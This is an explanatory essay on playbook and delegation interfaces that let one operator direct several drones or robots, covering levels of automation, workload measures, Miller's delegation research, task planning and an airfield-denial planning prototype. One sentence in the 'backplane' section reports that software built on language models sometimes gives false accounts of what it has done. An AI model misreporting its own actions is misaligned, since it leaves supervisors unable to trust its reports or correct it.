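# Playbook and delegation interfaces for commanding many automated vehicles

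## Three ways for one person to control several vehicles

A delegation interface is software that lets one person direct several automated vehicles by naming a task and leaving much of the detail to the machine. The vehicles are usually drones, but the same approach works for ground robots and boats. The person directing and supervising them, called the operator, picks a task from a prepared list, such as "watch this road", and the software turns it into routes, speeds and camera angles for each vehicle. Researchers call each prepared task a play and the collection a playbook, after an American football team's book of set moves. The operator can also give finer orders, down to the individual points a vehicle should pass through.

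Most of the research on these interfaces has military funding, and most of the experiments took place in simulators. Experimenters usually compare plays with either waypoint control, which leaves nearly all the planning to the operator, or full autonomy, which leaves nearly all of it to the software.

### Watching a road and a building

Suppose an operator at a map display has four camera drones in the air. The operator must keep both doors of a building in view all afternoon and report any truck that comes down a nearby six-kilometre road.

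Under waypoint control, the operator tells each drone which points to travel to. An autopilot flies the drone between points, and the operator does everything above that level. For the building, the operator draws one loop to the north and another to the south, at different heights so that the drones cannot collide, and aims a camera at each door. For the road, the operator draws two long routes and times them so that the drones do not bunch up at one end. With eight points per route, the operator has to place thirty-two points. When a drone runs low on fuel, the operator has to notice, send it home and extend another drone's route to cover the gap. When a truck turns off the road, the operator must redraw a route every minute or so to follow it, while the other three drones fly on unattended. The operator also has to remember which drone has which job, how long each can stay up, and what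 needed doing next when the truck appeared. Several studies call this manual control, which is a little misleading because the autopilot still does the steering.

With plays, the operator gives two orders: "watch building", with the building marked on the map, and "watch road", with the two ends of the road marked. The operator can say which drones go where or let the software choose. The software works out the loops, heights and spacing, and the operator checks the plan and starts it. The operator still watches the camera pictures for trucks and checks that the drones are carrying out the play correctly. The operator has fewer routes to remember, but now has to remember what each play involves and what the software may do unasked, such as swapping two drones when one runs low on fuel.

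Naming a task is quick but imprecise. Miller, Funk and colleagues (2002), in *A Playbook Interface for Mixed Initiative Control of Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Teams*, give the example of a pilot who orders an uncrewed wingman to "Reconnoiter" a certain area. The order leaves the wingman free to take any path at any speed, so a pilot who cares about the path has to say more. Young and Kott (2016), in *A Survey of Research on Control of Teams of Small Robots*, distinguish the playbook from "sequencing", in which the operator assigns tasks to the robots one by one and then adjusts their timing. They point out that an operator can combine the two by starting with a play and giving one robot a new task when needed. In the truck example, the operator could pull one drone off the road, steer it after the truck by waypoints, and leave the other three to their plays.

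Under full autonomy, the operator gives orders only before launch, entering the goal (both doors and the road under watch until six o'clock) and some limits (stay south of the river). The software then divides up the work, replaces drones as their fuel runs down, and decides whether to send one after the truck. The operator still has plenty to watch, despite having almost nothing else to do. If a drone leaves the building, the operator has to judge whether it left for a good reason, which requires remembering the goal and the limits and working out why the software sent it away.

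### Supervisory control and levels of automation

Engineers call all arrangements of this kind supervisory control. A person directs and monitors automation that does the moment-to-moment steering, and steps in from time to time to give new instructions or take over. Much of the vocabulary comes from work on undersea machines at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in the 1970s. Divers were reaching depths where the work became too dangerous, and nobody could yet build a robot to do it alone, so the MIT engineers looked for ways to share the work between a person on the surface and a computer. One of them, T. L. Brooks, was building a robot arm that could remember tasks. The operator could guide the arm through unscrewing a nut and dropping it in a box, then save the sequence. The saved sequence was already close to a play, because the operator could run it with one button and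 the software shifted the unscrewing motions to wherever the arm was at that moment.

The best-known product of this work is a scale. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, set out ten levels of automation, which run from a person who decides everything to a computer that does. In paraphrase:

1. The person does the whole job up to the point of handing it to the computer to carry out.
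2. The computer helps by working out the options.
3. The computer works out the options and suggests one, which the person need not follow.
4. The computer selects an action, and the person may or may not take it.
5. The computer selects an action and carries it out if the person approves.
6. The computer selects an action and tells the person in time to stop it.
7. The computer does the whole job and always tells the person what it did.
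8. The computer does the whole job and tells the person only if the person asks.
9. The computer does the whole job and tells the person only if its program rates the news as worth telling.
10. The computer decides whether to do the job at all, and whether to tell the person.

Levels 5 and 6 matter most for controlling several vehicles. At level 5, called management by consent, the software proposes an action and waits for the operator to approve it. At level 6, called management by exception, the software proposes an action and goes ahead unless the operator objects. If the software proposes a swap for the drone that is low on fuel, an operator managing by consent may be too busy with the truck to approve it, leaving the drone circling until it has to land in a field. Under management by exception, the swap goes ahead after, say, thirty seconds, so a busy operator may let through a bad swap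 that leaves one of the doors uncovered. Some simulator experiments have favoured management by consent and others management by exception. Some operators working by exception also showed automation bias, a tendency to accept what the computer proposes without checking it.

The scale fits a play awkwardly because one play can span several levels. An operator who calls "watch road" has chosen the task without help, which belongs near the bottom of the scale. The software then picks the route and flies it, which is level 5 if the operator must approve the plan and level 7 if not. A fuel swap later in the same play may run at level 6. Miller's *Using Delegation as an Architecture for Adaptive Automation* describes a level in such frameworks as a label for a range of fairly similar relationships between people and automation. A single number is therefore a rough guide to what an operator with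 a playbook does, but it is still useful for describing experiments, because an experimenter can fix the level for one group and change it for another.

### Workload and situation awareness

Two measurements recur in those experiments. Workload is the mental demand that a task puts on the operator. The usual way to measure it is to ask, and the usual form is the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), which Sandra Hart and Lowell Staveland published in 1988. After a run, the operator rates six things on scales from 0 to 100: mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, effort, frustration, and how well the task went (where a high score means badly). In the full version the operator also goes through the fifteen possible pairs of these and picks, from each pair, the one that contributed more to the load. The number of times an item wins is its weight, from 0 to 5, and the overall score is

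workload = (w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + w₆r₆) / 15,

where each r is a rating and each w its weight. An operator who picks time pressure in all five of its pairs thereby gives it a third of the total. Many experimenters skip the pairs and take the plain average of the six ratings.

These scores are people's impressions of a task they have just finished, and no particular score marks the point of overload. A 45 in one simulator may not mean the same as a 45 in another. The scores are more informative when the same or similar people do the same mission with two different interfaces.

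Situation awareness is the operator's grasp of what is going on. The psychologist Mica Endsley divided it into noticing the relevant facts, understanding what they mean, and foreseeing what will happen next. The operator with four drones might notice that drone 3 is north of the building, understand that no other drone can see the north door, and foresee that drone 3 will run out of fuel before a replacement can get there. A common test is to freeze the simulation, blank the screen and ask the operator questions about the situation.

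Low workload is good only if the operator's awareness does not fall with it. Under full autonomy, an operator may report low workload but be unable to say where the drones are. An operator using waypoint control may know exactly where one drone is, having just drawn its route, but have lost track of the rest.

### Where playbook interfaces came from

Christopher Miller, Robert Goldman, Harry Funk and the psychologist Raja Parasuraman developed the playbook idea from about 1999. Their model was the quarterback, who calls a play the whole team already knows instead of commanding every player's every movement. Honeywell, the controls manufacturer, paid for the first formulation and the first prototype. DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, also funded the work, partly through a contract with the Army's Aviation and Missile Command. By 2002 Miller and Funk were at Smart Information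 Flow Technologies (SIFT), a small Minneapolis firm that trademarked the name Playbook. The inventors therefore had both a commercial and a scientific interest in the idea.

### Why military planners want one operator for many vehicles

The most obvious reason to have one person control several vehicles is to reduce staffing. According to Miller and colleagues, the drones flying over Afghanistan in 2002 were said to need four to five controllers each, all of them fully occupied, and the drones generally flew alone. At that rate, five aircraft would have needed twenty to twenty-five people. DARPA's goal was for one person to control five or more. The ratio has improved since then, but by less than DARPA hoped. Breaking Defense (2026) reported in January that a military drone still needs at least one trained operator for all but the most basic tasks.

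The operator may also have other things to do. Young and Kott imagine an infantry platoon that has cleared a building and leaves three to five small robots to guard it instead of a squad of soldiers. The soldier in charge of the robots has moved on with the platoon and is probably still fighting, so cannot draw routes for each robot.

"Mosaic warfare" is a DARPA concept for replacing some large, expensive units with many small ones that commanders can combine as needed. In *Mosaic Warfare*, a study sponsored by DARPA, Clark, Patt and Schramm (2020) give the example of replacing three destroyers with a frigate and several uncrewed boats. They expect that commanders and their staffs would struggle to manage so many more units, and that junior officers cut off from headquarters would have no planning staff. They propose "human command and machine control", in which the commander sets the aim,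 assigns the tasks and says which forces are available. The software then proposes which units should do what, and the commander reviews the proposal.

That is delegation on the scale of a campaign, and the evidence for it is limited. Clark and colleagues ran three wargames to test the concept, but the control system in the games had none of the modelling a real one would need, and the players tended to accept its plans without much questioning. It is hard to tell from these games whether commanders would catch a bad plan from a real system.

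Even so, in January 2026 the Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), the Pentagon's office for adopting commercial technology, opened a prize challenge worth up to $100 million for an "Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator", software that would turn a commander's intent into orders for a whole fleet. In the announcement (DIU, 2026), Lieutenant General Frank Donovan said he wanted people to command in plain language, "not by clicking through menus or programming behaviors". In November the Pentagon announced progress and listed lower operator workload among its aims, but it will publish the results only when the challenge ends, according to Newsroom America's *Pentagon Advances Software to Let One Operator Command Mixed Drone Fleets* (2026).

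### What the experiments set out to test

The early case for plays was based on reasoning. In 2002 Miller and colleagues expected plays to improve situation awareness, balance workload better and raise overall performance, but they acknowledged that they did not yet have a simulation rich enough to test any of this. Later experiments covered three topics.

One issue is workload: whether an operator who calls plays has less to do and think about than one who places waypoints, and whether the freed attention goes to something useful, such as spotting the truck sooner. Another is flexibility. An operator who can choose between a play and direct control for each order might do better than one held to a single method, but the time spent choosing and switching might cancel the advantage. The last is recovery. If the truck does something that no play covers, or a play sends a drone to the wrong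 place, the operator has to notice and take over in time, perhaps after an hour in which the software has done nearly all the flying.

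## What it means to delegate a task to a machine

To delegate is to give a subordinate a task and some authority over how to do it, while staying responsible for the result. Miller, in *Delegation Architectures*, points out that people have been controlling independent agents in this way for thousands of years, and that the agents just happened to be other people. He proposes that operators should direct automated vehicles in the same way, and lists six requirements for the relationship:

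1. The supervisor remains responsible for the outcome and keeps the authority that goes with that.
2. The supervisor can give orders in as much or as little detail as the occasion needs, within what the subordinate is able to follow.
3. The subordinate knows a good deal about the work and can do a good deal of it.
4. The supervisor knows the subordinate's limits, and either stays within them or gives closer instructions and oversight when in doubt.
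5. Supervisor and subordinate share a language for orders. It has to be easy to use, suit different situations, and have terms for tasks, goals and limits.
6. Each order marks out an area in which the subordinate may decide. The supervisor can still insist on some check-ins, but saves more work by leaving more to the subordinate.

A delegation interface therefore has to allow orders at any level of detail. The list also implies that operators need to know the software's limits. An operator who does not know that the software loses track of trucks under trees will delegate badly even with the best interface.

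### Five kinds of order

Miller distinguishes five kinds of orders, and each gives the subordinate a different duty. The table applies them to the earlier example of four drones watching two doors and a road.

| Kind of order | Example | What the software must do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Goal (a state of the world to bring about) | "Keep both doors in view until six." | Achieve it by any means available, or report that it cannot. |
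| Plan (a series of actions) | "Fly one drone around the north loop and one around the south loop until six." | Follow the plan if possible, whatever the outcome, or report that it cannot. |
| Things to avoid | "Do not cross the river." | Avoid them if possible, or report that it cannot. |
| Stipulation (something every acceptable plan must include) | "Use drone 3 for the north door." | Include it if possible, or report that it cannot. |
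| Policy (what is better or worse) | "The doors matter more than the road." | Choose the actions that do best by that standard. |

Goal orders and plan orders differ in what the software must do when something goes wrong. Suppose a tall removal van parks in front of the north door at three o'clock and blocks the view from the drone's loop. Under the plan order, the drone keeps circling and films the side of the van until six, and the software has still carried out its order. Under the goal order, the software has to find another angle or tell the operator that it can no longer see the door. If instead the wind is too strong at the height the plan gives for the north loop, the software must report that it cannot follow the plan, even though a lower loop would show the door well. Under a goal order, it could fly the drone lower. An operator may still prefer the plan, for instance because a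 helicopter is due to pass over the building and its pilot needs to know where the drones will be.

In Miller's scheme, calling a play is a plan order, though often a very loose one. In his prototype for combat drones, an operator who chose "Airfield Denial" had to add only a target, a home base, a staging point and a rendezvous point, all of which are stipulations. The planning software could work out the rest. The prototype stored only tasks and left their goals implicit, so the operator could order an airfield-denial mission but could not order the destruction of an airfield by whatever means worked. Miller wants later versions to keep checking the plan during the flight and report when a headwind or a broken part makes it unlikely to succeed. Such checks would help with the removal van only if someone had given the software the purpose of the loops.

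Policies are useful when the operator has to give orders before knowing what will happen. Miller's example is a system that shares out scarce radio bandwidth among army units. A commander writes rules that assign an importance to each kind of request, such as 0.2 for weather information in general and 0.8 for weather information that a reconnaissance task needs from a particular satellite. The rules usually run from most to least specific, and the first one that fits a request sets its value. The drone operator could likewise assign 0.9 to a vehicle stopped at either door, 0.5 to any other vehicle on the road and 0.1 to everything else. If two drones had to land early, the software could use these values to help decide where to send the remaining two.

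A commander's superiors may have different priorities, so the system also combines policies up the chain of command. In one of Miller's examples, a commander rates a request at 0.9. The next commander up rates it at 0.5 and has chosen to override the subordinate's rating, so it becomes 0.5. The top commander rates it at 0.7 and has chosen to average that with the 0.5, so the final rating is 0.6.

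None of Miller's systems could accept all five kinds of order. The playbook prototypes accepted plans and stipulations, and the bandwidth system accepted policies. Miller described these systems as proofs of concept that had not yet been rigorously tested.

### The argument from human delegation

Miller's case for building such systems rests on an analogy, which one can set out in four steps:

- People already control capable subordinates by delegating to them, and this works.
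- Delegation lets a supervisor trade effort against control.
- Software can share enough knowledge of the work to take orders in the same way.
- Interfaces for automated vehicles should therefore imitate delegation between people.

Miller cites the long record of delegation between people, particularly in war, as evidence that it works. He also admits that it can make more work than it saves, as anyone who has had a poorly trained or badly matched subordinate knows. Losing armies delegated too, so the historical record is hard to use as evidence.

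The US Army teaches commanders to state their intent, the purpose behind an order, so that subordinates can act sensibly when the plan breaks down. In *Communicating Intent and Imparting Presence*, Shattuck tested this in four active battalions. Each battalion commander issued orders for a defensive battle to four company commanders, who had a week to write their own orders. Shattuck then gave each company commander two surprises. In one, the enemy had blocked the company's mission, but the company could still serve the battalion's wider aims. In the other, the company had finished its mission easily and had to decide what to do next.

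The battalion commanders judged that the responses matched their intent in 17 of the 32 cases (53%). Three of those 17 matched by luck, because the company commander had misread the situation. In three others of the 17, the decision differed substantially from what the battalion commander had wanted, but the battalion commander accepted it as broadly right. Leaving out those six, the responses matched in 11 of the 32 cases (34%).

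That is a poor result for officers from the same army whose orders contained enough information to get the answer right. In some cases the two commanders did not even agree on the meaning of a standard military term; Shattuck's example is "delay". Other company commanders stuck to their assigned mission when events nearby had put the battalion's aims at risk, much as software would under a plan order. The study was small, and every case involved a plan that no longer fitted, so it doesn't show how often delegation works under ordinary conditions. A company commander who departed from the expected answer may also have had a good idea. But operators most need subordinates to understand the purpose of an order when the plan stops fitting, and human delegation seems least reliable then.

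The trade-off between effort and control is easier to defend. The pilot can order a wingman to "Reconnoiter" with one word, and add more when the route matters. The supervisor can also keep control by limiting the subordinate's authority, however long or short the order is. In *Using Delegation as an Architecture for Adaptive Automation*, Miller lists seven grades of authority. A subordinate with full authority acts and need not report anything, while one with "inform" authority acts and reports what it did. Next come "override" and "approval", which are much the same as management by exception and management by consent. A subordinate with "recommend" authority only suggests a plan, and the supervisor decides what to do and who will do it. One with "monitor" authority comments on the supervisor's own plan. At the lowest grade, the subordinate has no authority, so the supervisor has not delegated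 the task. The drone operator could mix grades within one job, letting the software space out the drones on the road freely but requiring approval before any drone left a door.

A short order saves effort only if the operator does not have to spend the saved effort working out what the software is doing. Miller (2014), in *Trust and Delegation*, notes that reviewing a subordinate's plan takes longer than calling a play but gives the supervisor a better idea of what the subordinate will do.

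The same paper also gives a strong reason to doubt that software shares enough knowledge with its operator. Miller uses the example of the "Hail Mary", a football play in which several players run far down the field and the quarterback throws a long pass to one of them. The captain does not need to tell the team not to shoot the opposing players, even though shooting them might help the play succeed, because everyone on the field knows the rules of football and of society. Miller calls this shared layer of rules and priorities the "backplane". It also helps people improvise. A quarterback who cannot get the pass away may run with the ball instead, because he knows that the play was meant to gain ground.

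The drone operator also relies on expectations that the order leaves unstated. A soldier told to watch the north door would report a fire on the roof without being asked. *Delegation-based conflicts between client and contractor*, a paper on autonomous agents, holds that in delegation generally, nobody can specify a task completely and a really helpful delegate often has to go beyond the literal request. But the operator may not want the software to do this in every case. A drone that leaves the door to get a better view of the roof might be helpful or might be a nuisance.

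Vehicle software has some backplane of unspoken assumptions. Many drones return to a set point when they lose the control signal, and raise an alarm when they have just enough fuel to get home. Miller suggests the software should also warn the operator before starting a play that would use the fuel needed to return. But he concedes that delegation is "not a panacea", because the explicit order and the unspoken assumptions can combine in ways nobody expected.

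Miller called common sense in machines a nearly eternal challenge, which was fair in 2014. Large language models now have much of the everyday knowledge he had in mind, and would probably identify a burning roof as worth reporting, but someone still has to supply the particular operator's priorities. Miller also counted it as an advantage that machines had never, "to date at least", deliberately misled a supervisor about following orders. That can no longer be safely assumed of software built on language models, which sometimes give false accounts of what they have done.

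I would therefore accept the claim about shared knowledge only for narrow, familiar jobs.

 For a job like circling a building, designers can write most of the assumptions down in advance.

### The objection from interdependence

A different objection is that handing over whole tasks is the wrong model for close teamwork. *Beyond Cooperative Robotics* (Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2011) criticises supervisory control and related approaches for concentrating on how much a machine can do alone. Automating part of a job also changes the rest of it, because the person and the machine depend on each other in new ways.

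Some of this dependence is "hard", meaning the work cannot go on without help, as when a drone must wait for approval. The rest is "soft", meaning the work could go on but goes better with help. Their examples include remarks such as "I'm running late" and "It has started to rain". They think the way teams handle soft dependence often separates the great ones from the good ones, and soft dependence is easy to leave out when dividing a job into tasks.

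*Coactive Design* (Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2014) sets out three requirements for people and machines working together. Each party must be able to see the relevant parts of the other's state and knowledge (observability), anticipate what the other will do (predictability), and influence it (directability). Assigning a task is one form of directability, so on this view a playbook meets part of that requirement, and the designer must meet the other two by other means. Meeting one need can also create another. For example, a blind person who gets a guide dog to help with finding the way then needs a way to tell the dog where to go.

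The group had already tested part of this. In *Autonomy and Interdependence in Human-Agent-Robot Teams* (Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2012), 24 students each played a computer game with a software partner. The two had to collect coloured blocks from nine rooms and deliver them in a set order. They could not see each other, and could see only the blocks in their own room. Each student played under four conditions, which differed in the orders the partner took: single steps, such as "go to room"; combined steps, such as "go to and enter room"; tasks, such as finding or delivering a colour; or the whole goal, after which it needed no more orders. The partner never made mistakes, but it reported only that it had finished what it was told to do.

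As the partner did more by itself, the students found it less demanding but had more trouble telling what it was doing and what it would do next. Both trends were very unlikely to be due to chance. With the goal order, the partner got in the student's way at doorways much more often, and the two sometimes carried blocks of the same colour when they needed only one. When asked which team had performed best, 63% of the students chose the one with task orders and 17% chose the one with the goal order.

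The performance results are less clear. Average completion times were shortest with task orders, but the differences were not statistically significant. Johnson and colleagues also report that 20 of the 24 students (83%) did not get their fastest time with the goal order. But with four conditions, one would expect 18 students (75%) even if the conditions made no difference.

The experiment also counts less against delegation than it may appear to. "Find a red block" is a delegated task, and the students liked that condition best. The experimenters deliberately left out reports on the partner's surroundings or choices, so the goal condition shows the drawbacks of delegating to a partner that tells you almost nothing. The student and the partner were also working on the same blocks. An operator whose drones watch separate doors has less need to coordinate with them, unless the operator starts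 steering one drone by hand through airspace that the others are using.

Miller (2014) argues in *Delegation and transparency* that automation cannot save people any mental work if they have to follow everything it does and why. What the software reports should depend on the order. In *Trust and Delegation*, Miller (2014) gives the example of a senior anaesthetist who oversees several others, and who wants to see each plan at the start, hear occasional updates, and be interrupted when something departs significantly from the plan. Similarly, if the order is to watch the north door, losing sight of the door is a reason for the software to interrupt.

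This answers much of the objection about observability, and the grades of authority give the operator further chances to step in. It does less to address soft dependence. A system that reports only departures from the order would not mention the fire on the roof, or the rain that will spoil the pictures in an hour. Designers would have to add such reports separately, as Johnson and colleagues recommend. Their argument allows the operator to keep using plays, but it counts against treating a good set of plays as a complete interface.

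### Naval experts compare tasks and goals

*Designing by Degree* (van Tuijn, van Dijk and colleagues, 2026), from the Dutch applied research organisation TNO, compared task and goal delegation for uncrewed boats sailing in a fleet. It started from an eight-level NASA scale of automation and named the levels. At level 4, "task delegation", the software proposes tasks for the boats and the person selects one. If the person doesn't choose in time, the software carries out its own proposal. At level 6, "goal delegation", the person sets goals, and the software generates tasks and starts on the best one. The person can intervene only after the task has begun.

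The researchers built an interface for each of these levels and had two experts in naval operations work through a scenario that went from low urgency to an acute threat. Each interface had strengths in different situations, and neither was clearly better throughout. The researchers then designed an interface that combined the two levels and showed it to two more experts. Its software gathers and interprets information largely by itself, as at level 6, and proposes ranked actions for the person to choose from, as at level 4. Safety-critical actions need the person's approval, but the boats can carry out routine manoeuvres, such as keeping clear of each other, without it.

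The experts' preferences again varied with the situation and the stage of the decision. Van Tuijn and colleagues conclude that a mixture best fits real operations, but acknowledge that they have not fully evaluated its claimed benefits. Four experts' opinions can help improve a design but are far too few to show that it works better. The researchers also warn that a person using the mixture may lose track of who is in control, or rely too much on the software's assessment of the situation.

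The comparison also mixes two changes, because moving from level 4 to level 6 replaces tasks with goals and moves the person's chance to object from before the action to after it. An expert who disliked level 6 during an acute threat might have been happy to give the boats a goal if they showed their plan before moving. Miller's separation of the order from the grade of authority suggests a cleaner experiment with four interfaces, in which operators give either tasks or goals and can object either before or after the boats act. Level 5, "play delegation", which the TNO researchers named but did not build, would also be worth adding. At that level, the software picks a play from a fixed set to suit the person's goals and limits, and the person has some time to veto it.

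## What a play contains and how software carries it out

A short order such as "watch road" works only if someone has already stored a description of what watching a road involves, in a form the software can use. This description, called a play, is a named template for a task. It has blanks for the details that change from one occasion to the next, and it allows a limited range of ways to do the job. Miller and colleagues treat the name as a label for the whole range, so an operator who calls the play authorises the software to use any variation within it.

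For the four drones in the earlier example, designers might write "watch road" like this:

| Part of the play | In "watch road" |
| --- | --- |
| Name | "Watch road" |
| Required blanks | The two ends of the road |
| Optional blanks | Which drones to use, how high to fly, when to stop (the software fills in whatever the operator leaves empty) |
| Required subtasks | Take off, fly to the road, patrol it, fly home |
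| Optional subtask | Gather at a meeting point |
| Alternatives | Patrol the whole road in turn, or give each drone its own stretch |
| Order | Take-off comes first, and any gathering comes before the flight to the road |
| Conditions | Skip take-off for a drone already in the air; send a replacement when a drone gets down to its fuel reserve |
| Primitive behaviours | Fly to a waypoint, hold a height, point the camera |

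The template exists before anyone has planned a mission. Miller and colleagues compare it to the knowledge of a pilot on the way into the briefing room, who knows which subtasks a ground attack can include, in what order, and roughly how long it takes, but nothing about that day's target. Calling the play creates a copy for the day, which the operator and the software complete by choosing among the alternatives and filling in the blanks. The copy is ready to fly once it has enough detail for the software to work out the rest. The amount of detail needed depends on the software. For example, if the route planner needs waypoints to start, someone has to enter them.

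The operator must fill in some blanks for other reasons. Miller and colleagues often required the operator to name the target even when the planner could perhaps have chosen one. With armed aircraft, designers have an obvious reason to leave that choice to a person.

A single play can cover many plans. In Miller and colleagues' sketch of a "Ground Attack" play, the aircraft must fly in (the "ingress"), attack the target and fly out. On the way in, they may or may not assemble. They may also suppress the enemy's air defences, and if they do, they must use artillery support, a decoy or an auxiliary attack. The first choice has two options and the second has four, including leaving the defences alone, so the play covers 2 × 4 = 8 outlines. If the job needs two aircraft and four are available, there are six possible pairs, which makes 48 combinations, not counting different routes.

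Designers also have to decide how finely to break down tasks. Miller and colleagues distinguish the lowest level at which an operator would want to give orders from the lowest level at which the software has to reason. An operator may need to set a speed in one application but never give an order more detailed than "move to position" in another. The software usually has to work out lower-level details such as flaps and trim tabs, or at least go far enough down to hand over to a control program that handles them. Nobody can usefully plan at that depth in advance, and a mission can be described in full detail only after it has happened. Miller and colleagues give the example of ordering a flap setting of 3.17 degrees at 13:42:27.16, which would be out of date long before the aircraft took off.

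### Macros, scripts and autopilot modes

A macro replays recorded commands. The MIT robot arm could also repeat a saved task from a new position, but it still made the same motions in the same order. A fixed script can include branches, such as "if the camera fails, fly home", but only those its author thought of. When the operator calls a play, the software puts the steps together from whichever methods suit the vehicles and conditions at that moment. Plays and scripts overlap, because a play with only one method for each subtask is a script with blanks to fill in, and a script with enough branches can do much of what a simple play does.

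An autopilot mode, such as holding a height or a heading, has no subtasks and keeps one aircraft in a given state until somebody changes it. Plays use these modes as building blocks.

A single-vehicle behaviour, such as circling a point, is harder to separate from a play, since a play may also need only one vehicle. Miller's *Using Delegation as an Architecture for Adaptive Automation* gives the example of "Overfly target", in which one aircraft flies close enough to a target to photograph it. The operator does not have to name the aircraft. The software can launch one or take over one already flying, and then repeats the subtask "Fly-to-Waypoint" as often as the route requires. With a plain circling command, the operator has to pick the drone and keep it clear of the others. Not all researchers use "play" this strictly. One Air Force scheme has "lower-level plays", which are short, simple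 manoeuvres that a pilot starts with a spoken command.

### Hierarchical task planning

The planner in the Playbook prototypes uses a technique called hierarchical task network planning. It needs a task to start from and a library of methods, each of which is a recipe for replacing one task with several smaller ones. A basic version works as follows:

1. Take the next task on the list.
2. If the control software can carry out the task directly, check that its conditions hold at that point in the plan. Then add it, and work out what will have changed afterwards, such as the drone's position and fuel.
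3. If the task is too big for that, pick a method whose conditions hold and put its subtasks on the list instead.
4. If no option works, go back to the most recent choice that had an alternative, and try the alternative.
5. Stop when the list is empty, or when there are no alternatives left to try.

Suppose it is four o'clock and the operator wants one drone over the road at all times until six, starting with drone 1, which is already there. Drones 3 and 4 are busy at the doors. Drone 1 has fuel for 70 minutes but needs 10 to fly home and 10 in reserve, so it can watch the road for 50. The planner first tries the method that uses a single drone, which falls 70 minutes short, so it goes back and tries a relay. Drone 2 is at the base with fuel for 100 minutes. It needs 10 to fly out, 10 to fly home and 10 in reserve, which leaves 70 on watch. Together the two drones can cover the full 120 minutes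 if drone 2 takes off at 4:40. If the operator then insists on keeping drone 2 at the base, no method is left and the planner has to report that it cannot produce a plan.

The prototypes combine this search with constraint propagation, which immediately identifies the options that each decision rules out. As soon as the operator has chosen drone 1 and an end time of six o'clock, the software can grey out the single-drone method on the menu, so the operator doesn't waste time filling in the details of a plan that cannot work.

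Other planners start from a goal and a list of possible actions, and search for any sequence that reaches the goal, including ones nobody wrote down. A hierarchical planner can only combine the recipes in its library, so it will miss some good plans. This restriction partly helps delegation, because an operator can check a plan made of familiar tasks more easily than an unfamiliar sequence of actions.

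### From the order to the controls

In the Playbook design, an order passes through several pieces of software on its way to the vehicle. The operator gives the order through a user interface, which may be a map, menus or a voice system. The interface must translate the order into the terms of the shared task model, the hierarchy of tasks that the operator and the software both use. This model lists what the vehicles do, because those are the tasks the operator will order. Miller and colleagues point out that it differs in this way from a traditional task analysis, which lists what the person does.

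The planner, called the Mission Analysis Component, works from the same model. It can check the operator's plan or complete a partial one. For specialised work, it can use other tools, such as a route planner. In the road example, the interface would fill in the blanks of "watch road" with the two ends of the road, the planner would choose the relay, and the route planner would supply the tracks.

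The finished plan goes to the event handler, a program that makes small moment-to-moment adjustments during the flight. It might slow drone 2 a little to let another aircraft pass. The event handler sends its instructions to the control algorithms, which set the throttle and move the control surfaces. If drone 2's engine failed, small adjustments would not keep the road covered, so the problem would have to go back to the planner or the operator.

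Miller and colleagues' diagram of the design labels the planner's output "provably correct plans". Such a proof can only show that a plan obeys the rules and figures in the model. If the model lists drone 2 as having fuel for 100 minutes and the real drone has enough for 85, the relay is still correct in that sense, but drone 2 has to leave the road at 5:45. Even with the right figures, the relay has no slack, so a drone that arrives five minutes late leaves the road unwatched for five minutes. Somebody has to put a safety margin into the model, or the planner will accept a plan that barely works.

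Another difficulty is that a play called in mid-flight may include steps the vehicle has already completed. In *Delegation Architectures*, Miller considers a drone in a holding pattern whose operator orders an attack on an airfield. The template starts with take-off, which the drone completed an hour earlier. A human pilot would skip that step automatically, but designers must program the software to compare the template with the current situation and either delete the step or mark it as done. In 2005 Miller still listed this as a challenge in building a real-time playbook.

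NASA has a separate planning tool that is also called Playbook but does not have this design. *Playbook for UAS*, by Gale, Karasinski and Hillenius, describes adapting that tool so that first responders at a disaster could plan, edit and monitor the flights of simulated drone swarms.

### Planning an "Airfield Denial" mission

Miller's group worked with Honeywell to develop a prototype of the design, a ground-based tool for planning combat-drone missions. It built on Honeywell's earlier simulations of uncrewed F-16s. The top half of the operator's screen showed the plan so far. The bottom half had a list of available aircraft on the left, the aircraft and weapons already selected in the middle, and a map on the right.

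The opening screen offered three plays: "Interdiction", "Airfield Denial" and "Suppress Enemy Air Defenses". Clicking "Airfield Denial" opened a menu where the operator could tell the software to plan the task or add more detail first. Either way, the operator had to supply the target and three other required places. To enter the target, the operator selected it on the menu and clicked on the map. The software already had a blank for the target, so the operator did not have to type coordinates or explain what the point was for.

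After setting those four items, the operator could press "Finish Plan" and leave everything else to the planner. An operator with more time, or less trust in the planner, could also specify the subtasks. Choosing "Ingress", for example, opened an empty template, with no default way of flying in. The aircraft could fly in formation or dispersed, but either way they had to take off and then fly to one or more locations. The operator could also limit the height of the take-off or drag particular aircraft from the list into the plan. At each step the planner removed options that earlier choices had ruled out. An operator who only cared about keeping the aircraft apart on the way in could select dispersed flight, press "Finish Plan" and let the planner arrange the attack and the return.

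The planner then rated the ways to complete the plan by the resources each would use, and selected the highest-rated one. The screen displayed its decisions, and the operator could undo any of the earlier choices. Another button, "Show Schedule", displayed a timeline of what each aircraft would be doing.

A workable plan for several aircraft took as few as five selections, presumably the play and the four places. Miller thought better planning software could reduce the number further. Five selections is impressively few for a mission of this kind, but the count doesn't include reviewing the finished plan.

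If the operator picked a target too far away for the aircraft's fuel, the planner reported the problem instead of producing a plan. A specific message such as "target out of range from this home base" is more useful than "no plan found" because it suggests what to change. A planner that has tried and rejected each method should be able to list why each one failed.

The prototype had some large gaps. Users could not define new top-level plays, from scratch or by combining existing ones, although the designers wanted to allow this. They also could not prohibit a task or the use of a resource. Miller and colleagues listed this ability as a requirement for the interface in 2002, but in 2005 Miller still described it in *Delegation Architectures* as something to add. An operator who wanted to say "do NOT fly through this valley", Miller's example, would have had to steer the route around the valley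 by other means, such as waypoints.

### Calling a play and following it on screen

A task diagram shows the order of steps, but Miller and colleagues found it a poor way to show which aircraft are involved, where they are and how long each step will take. Operators therefore also need a map and some kind of timeline.

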